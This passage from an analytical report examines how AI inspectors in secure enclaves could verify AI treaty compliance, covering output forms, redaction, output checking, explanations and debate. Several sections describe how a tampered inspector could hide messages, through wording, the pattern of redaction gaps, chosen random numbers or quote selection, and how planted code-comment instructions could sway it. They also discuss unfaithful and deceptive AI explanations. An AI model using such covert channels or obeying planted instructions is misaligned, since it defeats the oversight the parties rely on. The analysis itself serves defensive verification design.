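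Stronger models can also lose accuracy in a fixed format when the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from a high-school mathematics competition in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems. Finding one concealed penalty in a large company's training code may well be near the limit of what an inspector can do, so a similar loss is a realistic worry.

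### Reasoning first and filling in the form last

Most of this loss disappears if the model reasons in free text and only its final answer has to follow the format. Researchers have tried two ways of doing this.

In the first, the model answers in free text, and then the same model or another one copies the answer into the form in a second call. Lee and colleagues tested this on 72 combinations of model, task and format. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 and worsened significantly in two. Letting the model think privately before it wrote the form helped more on average but less reliably, with 43 improvements and 11 losses.

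The second way needs only one call. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, the mask stays off until the model produces a trigger token, and then the software makes the model write the form. If the trigger is an opening brace, the character that starts a JSON form, the model may write one in the middle of its reasoning and get cut off. Nguyen and colleagues almost eliminated this problem by using only the model's end-of-text marker as the trigger. An AI inspector would need the same precaution, because the program code it quotes in its reasoning contains many braces.

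The table shows accuracy in percent. The first two rows are for grade-school mathematics problems from *Thinking Before Constraining*. The last two are for the competition problems from Fan, who reran the test for this comparison and got slightly different baselines.

| Model | Free text | Format throughout | Reasoning first, then format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 48.9 | 77.9 |
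| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7 | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 |

Llama and Gemma did better with a final form than with free text alone partly because the scoring program missed free-text answers that lacked a phrase such as "answer is". A form makes the answer easy to find and can also rule out impossible answers. In *Constrained Decoding*, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allowed only four-letter answers. With the same reasoning, adding the mask raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 60.7% to 66.1% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 86.8% to 89.9%.

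The worst way to enforce a format is to make the model answer in it immediately, before writing out any reasoning. Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a function call, which is a structured message that one program sends to another. The model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. An inspector that had to begin its output with one of four verdicts could lose accuracy in the same way.

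The two-stage approach suits an inspection because the inspector can reason freely inside the enclave, and only the fixed form has to leave it. The inspector can write many pages analyzing the reward code, and the filter will send out only five numbers. The filter discards the pages unless the parties have agreed to staged disclosure, in which case they can seal them for a possible dispute.

The evidence for this is good but indirect. The tests used short problems with known answers, and many of the models were small, while an inspector has to read thousands of files before it answers. The parties should compare the same model with and without the form on realistic files, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends for any model that has to fill in a schema.

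### Violations that nobody foresaw

A form lists only what its authors thought of. The company whose models do their intermediate work in unreadable numbers, for example, breaks none of the twelve clauses, so the inspector has to answer "compliant". The proof in *Constrained Decoding* assumes that the correct answer is on the list, so it doesn't cover this case. If the correct answer is missing, the mask forces the model to choose something else.

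The parties could add "other" as a thirteenth value in the list of clauses, which would raise the form's capacity by only about a tenth of a bit, to 12.6 bits. Getting the inspector to use "other" would be harder than adding it.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave models multiple-choice mathematics questions with the correct option removed. They instructed the models to abstain if no option was valid and warned that a wrong choice would lose points. Among the questions each model had answered correctly every time when the right option was there, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano on 45.5%. These models could work out the correct answer but chose a different one because it was on the list.

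Smaller models have shown the same tendency in other settings. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), Gemma mishandled the option "Something else" in about 29% of its multiple-choice answers and Llama in about 14%. Both kept recalculating until the result matched a listed number. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), Qwen2.5-3B had to choose a software tool for each request, or "None" if no tool was suitable. Restricting its output to the list cut its reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the list made it more likely to name a tool.

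An inspector with this habit would force a new kind of violation into the nearest familiar clause, or call it compliant. Clear instructions help. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions when it was told only about the penalty, and on 9.1% when it was also told that there might be no valid option. Changing the size of the penalty made hardly any difference. It might also help to ask the inspector a separate yes-or-no question before it fills in the form, about whether it found anything that undermines the purpose of the agreement and that no clause covers. The answer would add one bit to the report, and the inspector would no longer have to weigh "other" against twelve more specific choices.

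By itself, "other" would leave the inspecting party alarmed but uninformed, so the parties need to agree in advance on what happens next. The inspector could fill in a second form that names one of eight purposes of the agreement and one of six areas of the company's work. For the company whose models reason in numbers, the entries might be "people can read the models' reasoning" and "model design". The second form can be filled in 48 ways, which amounts to 5.6 bits of information. That would be enough for the inspecting party to propose a precise new question, which the inspector could answer with an ordinary verdict once both sides had signed it.

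A tampered inspector could choose "other" at any inspection to send the extra 5.6 bits, so the parties have to count those bits in every inspection's budget. Any big company does many unusual things, so even an honest inspector that reported each of them would keep the two sides negotiating new questions all year. The parties might allow the second form only twice a year and have the inspector save it for the most serious cases, though a third surprise would then have to wait.

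They can also look for gaps in the lists without exchanging secrets. Each state could run the inspector on its own companies' files and let it write full reports that only that state would read. If the reports kept describing something the form couldn't express, the state could propose a new clause. A cheating state wouldn't disclose its own trick, but the other side might find the same trick in one of its own laboratories.

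For companies, Rinberg proposes a more direct solution, in which the human auditor who sets up the automated checks returns from time to time to check that they are still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions. Rival states would find these visits much harder to accept, for the same reasons they would object to human inspectors.

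## What human redaction can and cannot remove

A familiar way to keep secrets out of a written report is redaction, in which somebody reads the report and removes passages before its release. A careful redactor could turn the passage about the offending training run into this:

> The run began on [removed]. A second model scored each answer [removed], and the training code subtracted [removed] of that score from the reward. The scoring model received the written reasoning along with the answer, so the penalty cannot have applied to the answer alone. According to the logs, the penalty was active for [removed].

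The redaction keeps the sentence that rules out an innocent explanation and removes the date, the order of the training stages, and the size and duration of the penalty. A competitor still learns that the company uses a second model to score the first model's answers. That may be common knowledge in the industry or a valuable hint. Only someone who knows both the company's methods and its rivals' could tell which, so the result depends heavily on who does the redacting.

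### When the inspected party redacts

The company knows best which details are secret, but a guilty company also wants to remove the evidence. It could cut the sentence about what the scoring model received and explain, truthfully, that the sentence reveals how its reward system works. A limit on the total length of cuts would do little to prevent this, because the sentence has 21 words, about 4% of a 500-word report.

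If the exit program sends the verdict before the company sees the report, the company can cut only the reasons. Removing the main argument for a "violation" verdict would leave the inspecting party no worse off than if it had received the verdict alone. Cuts to a "compliant" report could do more harm. If the inspector wrote that nine days of logs were missing, the company could remove that sentence and leave the inspecting party more confident than the evidence justifies.

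METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from its October assessment, so it could tell readers whether the findings depended on that evidence. This guards against a company cutting whatever is awkward, and it works because readers have some reason to believe METR. If the reviewer were an agency of a rival state, it might complain about every cut, and nobody else could tell whether the complaints were fair.

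California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires leading AI developers to publish safety documents. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The duty to keep the original probably matters more than the duty to explain. "Trade secret" is an easy reason to give, and a reader of the published version can't check it. But a company that knows an investigator may later read the missing sentence has to consider how the cut would look. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to compare the two versions before publication, and between rival states no investigator would have the power to demand the original.

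### When the inspecting party's own staff redact

The inspecting party could instead let a few cleared officials read the full report and pass a shorter version to everyone else. The company then couldn't hide a violation. But if the inspecting party is a rival state, any secret in the full report, such as a training recipe, has already reached the people the company most wanted to keep it from. A security clearance makes officials answerable to their own government, which may be the one that wants the recipe.

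The officials might also redact poorly, because they may not know which of the forty training settings are standard and which took the company a year of experiments to find.

A national regulator that inspects companies under its own laws is in a better position, because a court can punish an official who leaks trade secrets.

### A neutral body and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has the final say over what a report reveals. A state that accuses another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, and the OPCW sends a team to the suspected site at short notice. The team must be as small as the task allows, and no citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on it.

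The accused state can limit what the inspectors see through a procedure called managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, and have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also restrict sample analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists are present, which turns a detailed measurement into something close to a fixed verdict. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it withheld is unrelated to the accusation.

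The accused state then sees a draft of the report within 20 days. It can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it doesn't want to leave the OPCW. The OPCW grants these requests where it can, but it makes the final decision. The convention's annex on confidentiality also limits inspection reports to facts relevant to compliance and requires staff to sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave their jobs.

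Under the OPCW's confidentiality rules (2008), states can classify the information they submit, and the level of protection depends on the classification. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016), which cover visits to sites that handle listed chemicals, have a line at the top of each page for one of four markings: highly protected, protected, restricted or unclassified.

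Two of these rules would carry over well to AI inspections. The accused would propose cuts, and someone else would decide on them. A company that withheld a passage would have to prove its point another way, for example by letting the inspector answer a further yes-or-no question about the scoring model.

The convention is weaker evidence that the arrangement would work under pressure. States have rehearsed challenge inspections, but none requested a real one in the convention's first 25 years. The OPCW's routine inspections show that states will let international staff write reports about their chemical plants, but a frontier training recipe may be worth much more to a rival than the details of a chemical plant, and it is far easier to carry away.

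A neutral body for AI would also need to know which details in a report were valuable. Its staff would have to guess if they saw only the report, and if they read the company's files to find out, they would become a second group of human inspectors. They would also have an incentive to cut too much, since a leak would cause a scandal and an unnecessary cut would usually go unnoticed.

### When a second AI model redacts

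A second model inside the enclave avoids the problem of human memory, because the parties can erase the model. But it has difficulty recognizing the secrets, because a training recipe has no labels like those in Duddu and He's tests.

The company could supply the labels by loading a private list of its secrets into the enclave, including the forty settings, the mixture of training data and the order of the stages. A short program could remove exact matches, and the second model could search for the same facts in other words. But a guilty company could add "what the scoring model receives" to the list. The second model would then remove the evidence, and the inspecting party couldn't object to the entry because it wasn't allowed to read the list.

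A report may also quote the company's files, so an instruction planted in a code comment could reach the second model through the quotation.

### What output checkers catch

Research data centers come closest to doing this kind of redaction routinely. They let approved researchers analyze confidential records such as medical histories or tax returns. The records stay inside a secure computer system. Before any result leaves, an output checker searches it for anything that could identify a person.

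OpenSAFELY is a British platform for research on health records. According to its *Review process for release requests*, two trained checkers independently examine every file and can approve it, approve it subject to changes, or reject it. Researchers must remove any count of seven or fewer and round the rest, so that nobody can identify a patient who is one of only three with a rare disease.

| Problem | Approximate share of rejections |
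| --- | --- |
| Counts not rounded | 30% |
| Too little context to judge the result | 25% |
| Low counts redacted wrongly | 20% |
| Underlying data missing | 10% |
| File type not allowed | 10% |

Even people who know the rule and state in writing how they applied it often apply it wrongly. That is a good reason to have a second person check any redaction.

Output checking is quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Of the 75 reviews that reviewers timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than thirty. At that speed, two people could easily check one inspection report a week.

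These figures count only the mistakes that checkers caught, so they can't show how often checkers miss something. The *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), from SACRO, a British project on partly automated checking, urged centers to monitor the error rates of both people and machines. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for such centers, still found no clear agreement on what a center should measure.

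A center could measure how much it misses by slipping in test files with known faults. The parties to an AI agreement could test their redactors the same way, by planting invented secrets in practice reports and counting how many the redactors miss.

Checking health statistics is easier than redacting inspection reports would be. A person can apply the "seven or fewer" rule to a table in seconds, but no number separates a harmless fact about a training run from a valuable one. Green and colleagues also advise centers to check statistics rather than whole papers. A paper has much more text to search, most of it irrelevant, and may still lack the figures a checker needs. The same reasoning favors a form over a 500-word report, even if a person will read every report.

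### Harmless details that add up

A reader can usually spot a secret that a report states in plain words, but a secret that follows from several harmless statements is much harder to find. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, gives an example of two results from one survey. The highest salary is €25,000 among people aged 18 to 23 and €35,000 among people aged 18 to 24. Neither result is about 24-year-olds alone, but together they show that a 24-year-old earned €35,000.

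Inspection reports could reveal a training recipe in the same way. Suppose an inspector reports that 12 of a company's 40 training runs used a second model for scoring, then adds an overlooked run and corrects the figures to 13 of 41. A rival that reads both versions can tell that the overlooked run used a scoring model. If the rival knows from another source which product came out of that run, it has learned something about how the company built that product.

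Green and colleagues call this problem unsolvable in theory, because a checker would have to consider every result that anyone has published or ever will. Even checking only past reports soon becomes impractical. After 100 reports, a redactor would need 100 comparisons to test a new one against each earlier report, 4,950 to test it against every pair, and 161,700 to test it against every group of three. In practice, centers set limits, such as comparing a new result only with recent ones by the same researcher.

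Strict rules about what a report may state can make disclosures harder to catch. Statisticians often forbid a result such as "0% of this group went to college", because it reveals something about every member. A researcher could instead write that 37% left school without qualifications and 63% got school qualifications but nothing higher. Those figures add up to 100%, so they also reveal that nobody went to college, but a checker is less likely to notice.

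Redaction is also difficult when the risk of disclosure depends on information the redactor doesn't have. If one company dominates a small town, the town's total sales are nearly the same as the company's. Green and colleagues point out that a checker can hardly see this from the total without knowing the individual figures behind it. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), OpenSAFELY's checkers have no direct access to the raw data and rely on experience to recognize risky results. A redactor of AI inspection reports would have to judge what a rival laboratory could work out by combining the report with its own failed experiments, which the redactor has never seen.

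### Two reviewers, two versions

Reviewers also disagree about what is secret. Government reviewers sometimes make different cuts in two copies of the same document, and a reader who has both can use each copy to fill the gaps in the other. Reviewers may even hide what is already public. In 2006, the Pentagon was blacking out the numbers of Minuteman and Titan missiles in old documents, although a defense secretary had published those numbers in 1971.

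Two separately redacted versions of a report can together reveal more secrets than either one alone. Suppose a report contains 20 secrets in plain words, and each of two reviewers misses a random tenth of them. If the reviewers prepare separate versions for separate readers, someone who sees both versions learns 3.8 secrets on average. If the second reviewer instead checks the first one's version, an average of 0.2 secrets remain.

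The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Some secrets are harder for everyone to recognize, and Green and colleagues warn that a second checker may become overconfident when the first has already passed a file. Still, an agreement that uses redaction should produce one redacted version of each report, however many people will read it.

### Codes that a reader cannot see

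Output checking isn't designed to stop someone who hides information on purpose. Green and colleagues list its assumptions, including that researchers aren't falsifying results to smuggle data out and aren't hiding information in their files. They consider both assumptions reasonable and well supported. Researchers want to publish, and anyone caught would lose access to the data.

Training slides in Statistics Denmark's *SDC Output checking* tell checkers to ask whether a picture has data embedded in it, and some centers restrict file types partly to guard against hidden data. These precautions don't help with a message encoded in the choice between "began" and "started", because both words are ordinary.

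Rival states can't assume that an AI inspector is acting in good faith, because someone may have tampered with it. If a redactor removed a third of a 500-word report, the remaining 450 or so tokens could still hide roughly 300 to 700 bits at the rates Pang and Bai measured. Having a second model reword the whole report will usually destroy a code that depends on exact wording, but a code based on the choice or order of facts can survive.

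A tampered inspector could even use an honest redactor to send its message. Suppose a report has 25 sentences and the redactor replaces every sentence that contains a secret with "[removed]". The inspector decides which sentences contain one. If it puts a secret, such as a training setting, in only the third, fourth and ninth sentences, the redactor will leave gaps in exactly those places. The pattern of gaps can carry up to 25 bits, even if the redactor makes no mistakes. Deleting the sentences without marking the gaps would hide the pattern, but then readers couldn't tell that anything was missing.

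### The double-blind evaluation of August 2026

The parties can avoid some of these problems by approving the program that decides what goes out before there are any findings to redact. Google DeepMind tried this in the enclave pilot it announced on August 27, 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the purpose to keeping a student from seeing exam questions in advance. The main outside evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, with its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

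In the approval process Trask and colleagues describe, each side uploaded its code and private material to the enclave. Each could then read the other's code, apart from approved redactions, and the enclave ran nothing until both had agreed. The two sides also settled beforehand who would receive the results. Whoever started the enclave could also switch it off, but had no other extra power.

AVERI's test used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Although the general design sends out aggregate scores, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's responses themselves, so AVERI apparently received text as well. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, adds that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.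 AVERI never saw the model's weights. The technical report doesn't give the model's scores.

Google could not have redacted those responses because no one there could read them. It could accept this because the responses came from a model answering test prompts and were much like what paying customers receive. An AI inspector's report would describe the company's private files, so a company would be reckless to release one without reading it.

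Advance approval was also less complete than the design calls for. Google's engineers found it too hard to run the model with only open-source components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code. The check on which software was running also depended on Google's own services. Two organizations on good terms can accept such gaps, but the United States and China could not. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, rather than the cost of computing. Lawyers and engineers from two rival states would presumably need longer.

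### Recording and comparing the cuts

If the parties use redaction, they can make it harder to abuse, for example by logging the length and category of every cut. The inspecting party would then know that the company removed one sentence about "reward code" from a report on whether it had misused its reward code. It could ask about that sentence or treat the finding with more suspicion.

The redaction log would also be a form, so the parties have to count its bits. If each entry gives one of five categories and one of four ranges of length, it can take 20 values and carry up to 4.3 bits. A log of ten cuts could then carry up to 43 bits, not counting the positions of the cuts. Exact lengths would reveal more, because a reader could use them to guess the removed text. For example, a gap of exactly 12 characters after "The run began on" would rule out some dates.

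A redaction log shows readers where information is missing but doesn't supply it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site by members of an international network of AI evaluators, calls for sharing enough information for readers to understand and trust the results. A heavily cut report may fall well short of that, even if its log is accurate.

The parties could also make sure that nobody rewrites a removed sentence later. The exit program could hash each sentence together with a random number and leave the hash in place of any sentence that is removed. If a dispute led the company to reveal the sentence, anyone could check it against the hash. The random number keeps readers from identifying a short sentence by testing guesses against the hash. The company has to supply this number after the text is final, because an inspector that chose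 the random numbers could use them to send a hidden message.

A third party could provide a stronger safeguard by reading both the full and redacted versions and reporting whether the cuts change the conclusion. METR did something like this for the public in the Anthropic assessment. For rival states, a human third party would again be a neutral body that knows the secrets.

An AI system in the enclave could make the comparison instead. It would read the full and redacted reports and choose one of four answers: the cuts don't affect the finding, they do, unsure, or error. The answer would reveal at most two bits of information. If the system answered that the cuts do affect the finding, the company could restore the sentence or offer other proof, as a state must under managed access. This would catch the company that removed the sentence about the scoring model. It would not detect a code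 hidden in the remaining sentences, because those are identical in both versions.

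## What an explanation is worth to a reader who cannot see the evidence

Suppose the redactors leave the inspector's main argument in the report. The inspecting party reads that the scoring model received the written reasoning along with the answer, but can't check this against the training code. An explanation usually helps because the reader can compare it with what it explains, but here only the inspector and the inspected party have seen the code.

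### Explanations that let people check an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps the person check the answer. The paper's main example is a maze. If the system answers only that a path exists, the person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system also draws the path, the person can check the answer in seconds by following it.

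Fok and Weld listed 29 decision tasks from earlier studies of people working with AI advice. In five of them, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the people and the AI together did better than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the same happened when people received only the AI's answer and a confidence score. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable, so the pattern supports their theory but doesn't really test it.

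An inspection report is like a list of turns for a maze that the reader has never seen.

The maze also shows why "violation" is easier to support than "compliant". A valid path proves that the maze can be solved, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that it can't. Similarly, a single reward that depends on a model's written reasoning proves a violation, but no example can prove "compliant", even to a reader with full access, because that verdict covers every reward the company computed.

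### What the reader can still check

A reader can check a report for contradictions. If the inspector writes that the run had 6,000 steps and later that the penalty was active for 6,400 of them, at least one number is wrong. The reader may also notice a conclusion that doesn't follow. In the example passage, the inspector concludes from the scoring model's input that the penalty can't have applied to the answer alone. That input rules out the simplest innocent explanation, but the scoring model may have been instructed to ignore the reasoning and score only the answer. A reader can spot this gap without seeing any code, and the inspector could close it by answering one more yes-or-no question.

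A reader learns more from finding a contradiction than from failing to find one. Suppose 80% of "violation" verdicts are correct, and readers find a contradiction in 5% of the reports for correct verdicts and 20% of the reports for wrong ones. Finding a contradiction would then lower the chance that the verdict is correct from 80% to 50%, but finding none would raise it only to 83%. A tampered inspector that writes well would leave no contradictions.

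The inspecting party may also know some facts from other sources. If it monitors the data center's electricity use, it can tell whether anything large was running on August 9. If the company has declared 41 training runs for the quarter and the inspector examined 40, it can tell that one was not examined. Such checks can catch an inspector that looked in the wrong place or didn't look at enough. They do much less to confirm the central claim, because a report can give a correct date for a penalty that never existed. Anyone who tampered with the inspector would make sure it got the dates right. Redactors also tend to cut details like these, since a competitor could use them too.

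The reader is best placed to judge how the inspector interpreted the rule, because the inspecting party has the rule's full text and probably helped to write it. It could dispute whether the rule covers penalties on length, or object to a "compliant" verdict from an inspector that took "any model" to mean "any model released to customers". The reader still cannot check the facts, but can follow all of the inspector's reasoning from those facts to the verdict.

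### Readers who got only an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested people in nearly the same position as the inspecting party. Their 162 participants read answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw three passages that a search program had picked out. A third saw only an explanation of the answer. The instructions described it as coming from a different AI, but in fact the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations. The averages that Irons and colleagues report imply roughly these rates:

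| What the reader saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages from the article | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation only | 98% | 40% |

The explanations made readers more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because most answers were right and the explanation group accepted nearly all of those. On the wrong answers alone, the gap in accuracy between the explanation group and the full-article group was very large, at 1.18 standard deviations. The readers seem not to have noticed, since all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments and the explanation group put the most trust in the AI that had produced the answers.

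If an inspector were wrong in 10% of its findings, a finding would have a 90% chance of being right before anyone reviewed it. If its readers behaved like these, approval by a reader who had only the explanation would raise that to 94%, and approval by a reader with the full source would raise it to 97%.

The experiment was a harsher test than an honest inspection would be. The model that wrote the explanations had instructions to justify every answer, even a wrong one, although it sometimes argued against the answer. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and a government's analysts would presumably read more critically. But explanations did the most harm when an answer drew on several parts of an article, and findings about training code usually draw on several parts of the code.

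The three short passages worked about as well as the full article, so an inspecting party might need only the few lines of code that compute the reward. Those lines are among the things the company would least want to show. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, participants cared most about the underlying evidence whether or not they also received explanations, and used the explanations mainly as a sign of where the system might be unreliable.

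### Readers who could see the whole question

Other experiments showed readers everything but gave them questions that were hard to answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI system's answers. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could tell which ones. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation or none.

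| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their data, every kind of explanation increased the difference between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Arguments for and against still look like the best choice for an inspection, since they led people to accept the fewest wrong answers. However, each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so chance could account for much of the ranking.

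Explanations didn't improve accuracy in a larger experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The 320 participants predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the same table of facts that the AI had used. People who also read an explanation in neutral language followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, but much of the increase seems to have come from cases in which the AI was wrong. The table wasn't enough to establish whether a student had passed, so even a good explanation gave people little to check.

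Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that an AI's explanations improved people's accuracy on logic questions but not on visual puzzles. On the puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised the accuracy of 27 people from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but made people more confident. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and people who also read its explanation got 72.5% right. Those who read the explanations did better than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Each group had only 20 people.

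An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an argument against the text. Checking the part of an inspection report that applies the rule to the stated facts is similar. The LSAT result is therefore a good reason to think that an explanation would help the inspecting party catch a misread rule, but no reason to think that the party could catch an invented fact.

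### False explanations

A tampered inspector could also use its explanation to make a false verdict more convincing. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured this effect with news headlines. The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI system and could then change their ratings. A bare label that wrongly marked a false headline as true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and a false explanation added another 0.32. False explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than bare false labels did.

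When a false headline came with a false explanation, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about it tended to believe it more.

Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They hadn't planned that comparison, and the difference may arise partly because honest explanations often confirm what people already believe, which leaves less room for their ratings to change. The comparison between false explanations and false labels given without explanations is more relevant to an inspection and doesn't have this problem.

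The explanations were primitive by current standards. GPT-3 wrote several for each headline and the researchers filtered them for quality, according to *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the study. A current model's explanations would probably not need this filtering.

Some false explanations wouldn't have supported the AI's label even if they had been true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation had this flaw, but the flaw made no significant difference for true headlines. Checking a report's logic is therefore worth doing, though it works only against a dishonest inspector whose reasoning is flawed.

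### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

An explanation can be true without being the reason for the verdict. For example, an AI inspector might find an internal email complaining about "reasoning penalties", decide on "violation" because of it, and then write a report that cites only the reward code. Researchers would call this report unfaithful because it doesn't describe how the inspector reached its verdict.

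If the code contains the penalty, the verdict is right anyway. Fok and Weld argue similarly that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether a person can check the answer. But a reader who can't check the answer has to judge the inspector's method, and an unfaithful report misdescribes that method. The danger is greatest when the inspector has followed an instruction planted in a code comment, because it may leave the comment out of its report and give an ordinary reason for the verdict "compliant".

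Palod and colleagues cite several papers, including Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), as evidence that models' answers don't always follow from the reasoning they write down. Some tests plant a hint in the question and look for signs that the model used it without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

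*Lie to Me* (2026) describes later tests with a similar pattern. One found that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it used only one type of hint. Another showed that a model can seem faithful and still omit key factors, and that model families differ sharply in this. A third suggested that a model's private reasoning may be more faithful than what it shows the user. If that holds for inspectors, the working notes in a sealed log would be a better record of how the verdict was reached than a polished report.

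Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful. When Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, participants agreed for 83% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. Yet the model that produced the answers also wrote the reasoning texts, while a different model wrote the arguments afterwards. The questioning agent in Agentic Witnessing also produced plausible reasons for findings about code it had never seen.

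The parties can test for one kind of unfaithfulness without opening any files. In separate runs, they could ask the inspector whether any reward depended on the written reasoning and whether every reward was independent of it. If the inspector answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong, whatever reasons it gives. The extra question would add at most two bits to the inspector's output.

### Debates about a hidden text

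The best evidence that people can judge a question without seeing the source comes from debates between AI models. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two copies of a model a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. The copies argued for different answers to a question about the story, and a judge who couldn't read it chose between the answers. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

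| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The judges did see quotations from the story, however. A program checked each one against the text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judges had instructions to trust only those. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

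An enclave could do the same for an inspection. A short program would search for each quoted line in the files the company had committed to and mark the ones it found. This would stop the inspector from inventing evidence. It would also limit hidden encoding, because the inspector could choose only which lines to quote, not how to word them. Choosing one line from ten million can still carry 23 bits. The quote would also reveal the line's contents, and a line that computes a reward may well contain a secret.

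Verified quotations can still mislead if only one side chooses them. When people with a single adviser went wrong, it was most often because the adviser was defending the wrong answer and they failed to get the key quotations out of it. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, which made AI judges more accurate with debaters but less accurate with a single adviser. Training an inspector to write convincing reports would therefore be a mistake.

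A debate would use many bits. The transcripts ran to 900 words, or about 1,200 tokens, which could carry at most roughly 20,500 bits. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) suggests that a shorter format might work. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% of the time with a single adviser. When two models argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, judges did almost as well as after a debate. Most of the benefit seems to come from seeing the evidence on both sides, so an inspector could write one paragraph for each possible verdict and leave out the rebuttals.

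### Debates without verified evidence

Debate helps less when nobody has a source text to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known technologies. About half of them started with a false belief. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Each question had only two options, though, so the final score was not far above guessing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a gain of 6.9 points from debate and a loss of 1.3 points with a single adviser on claims about COVID-19.

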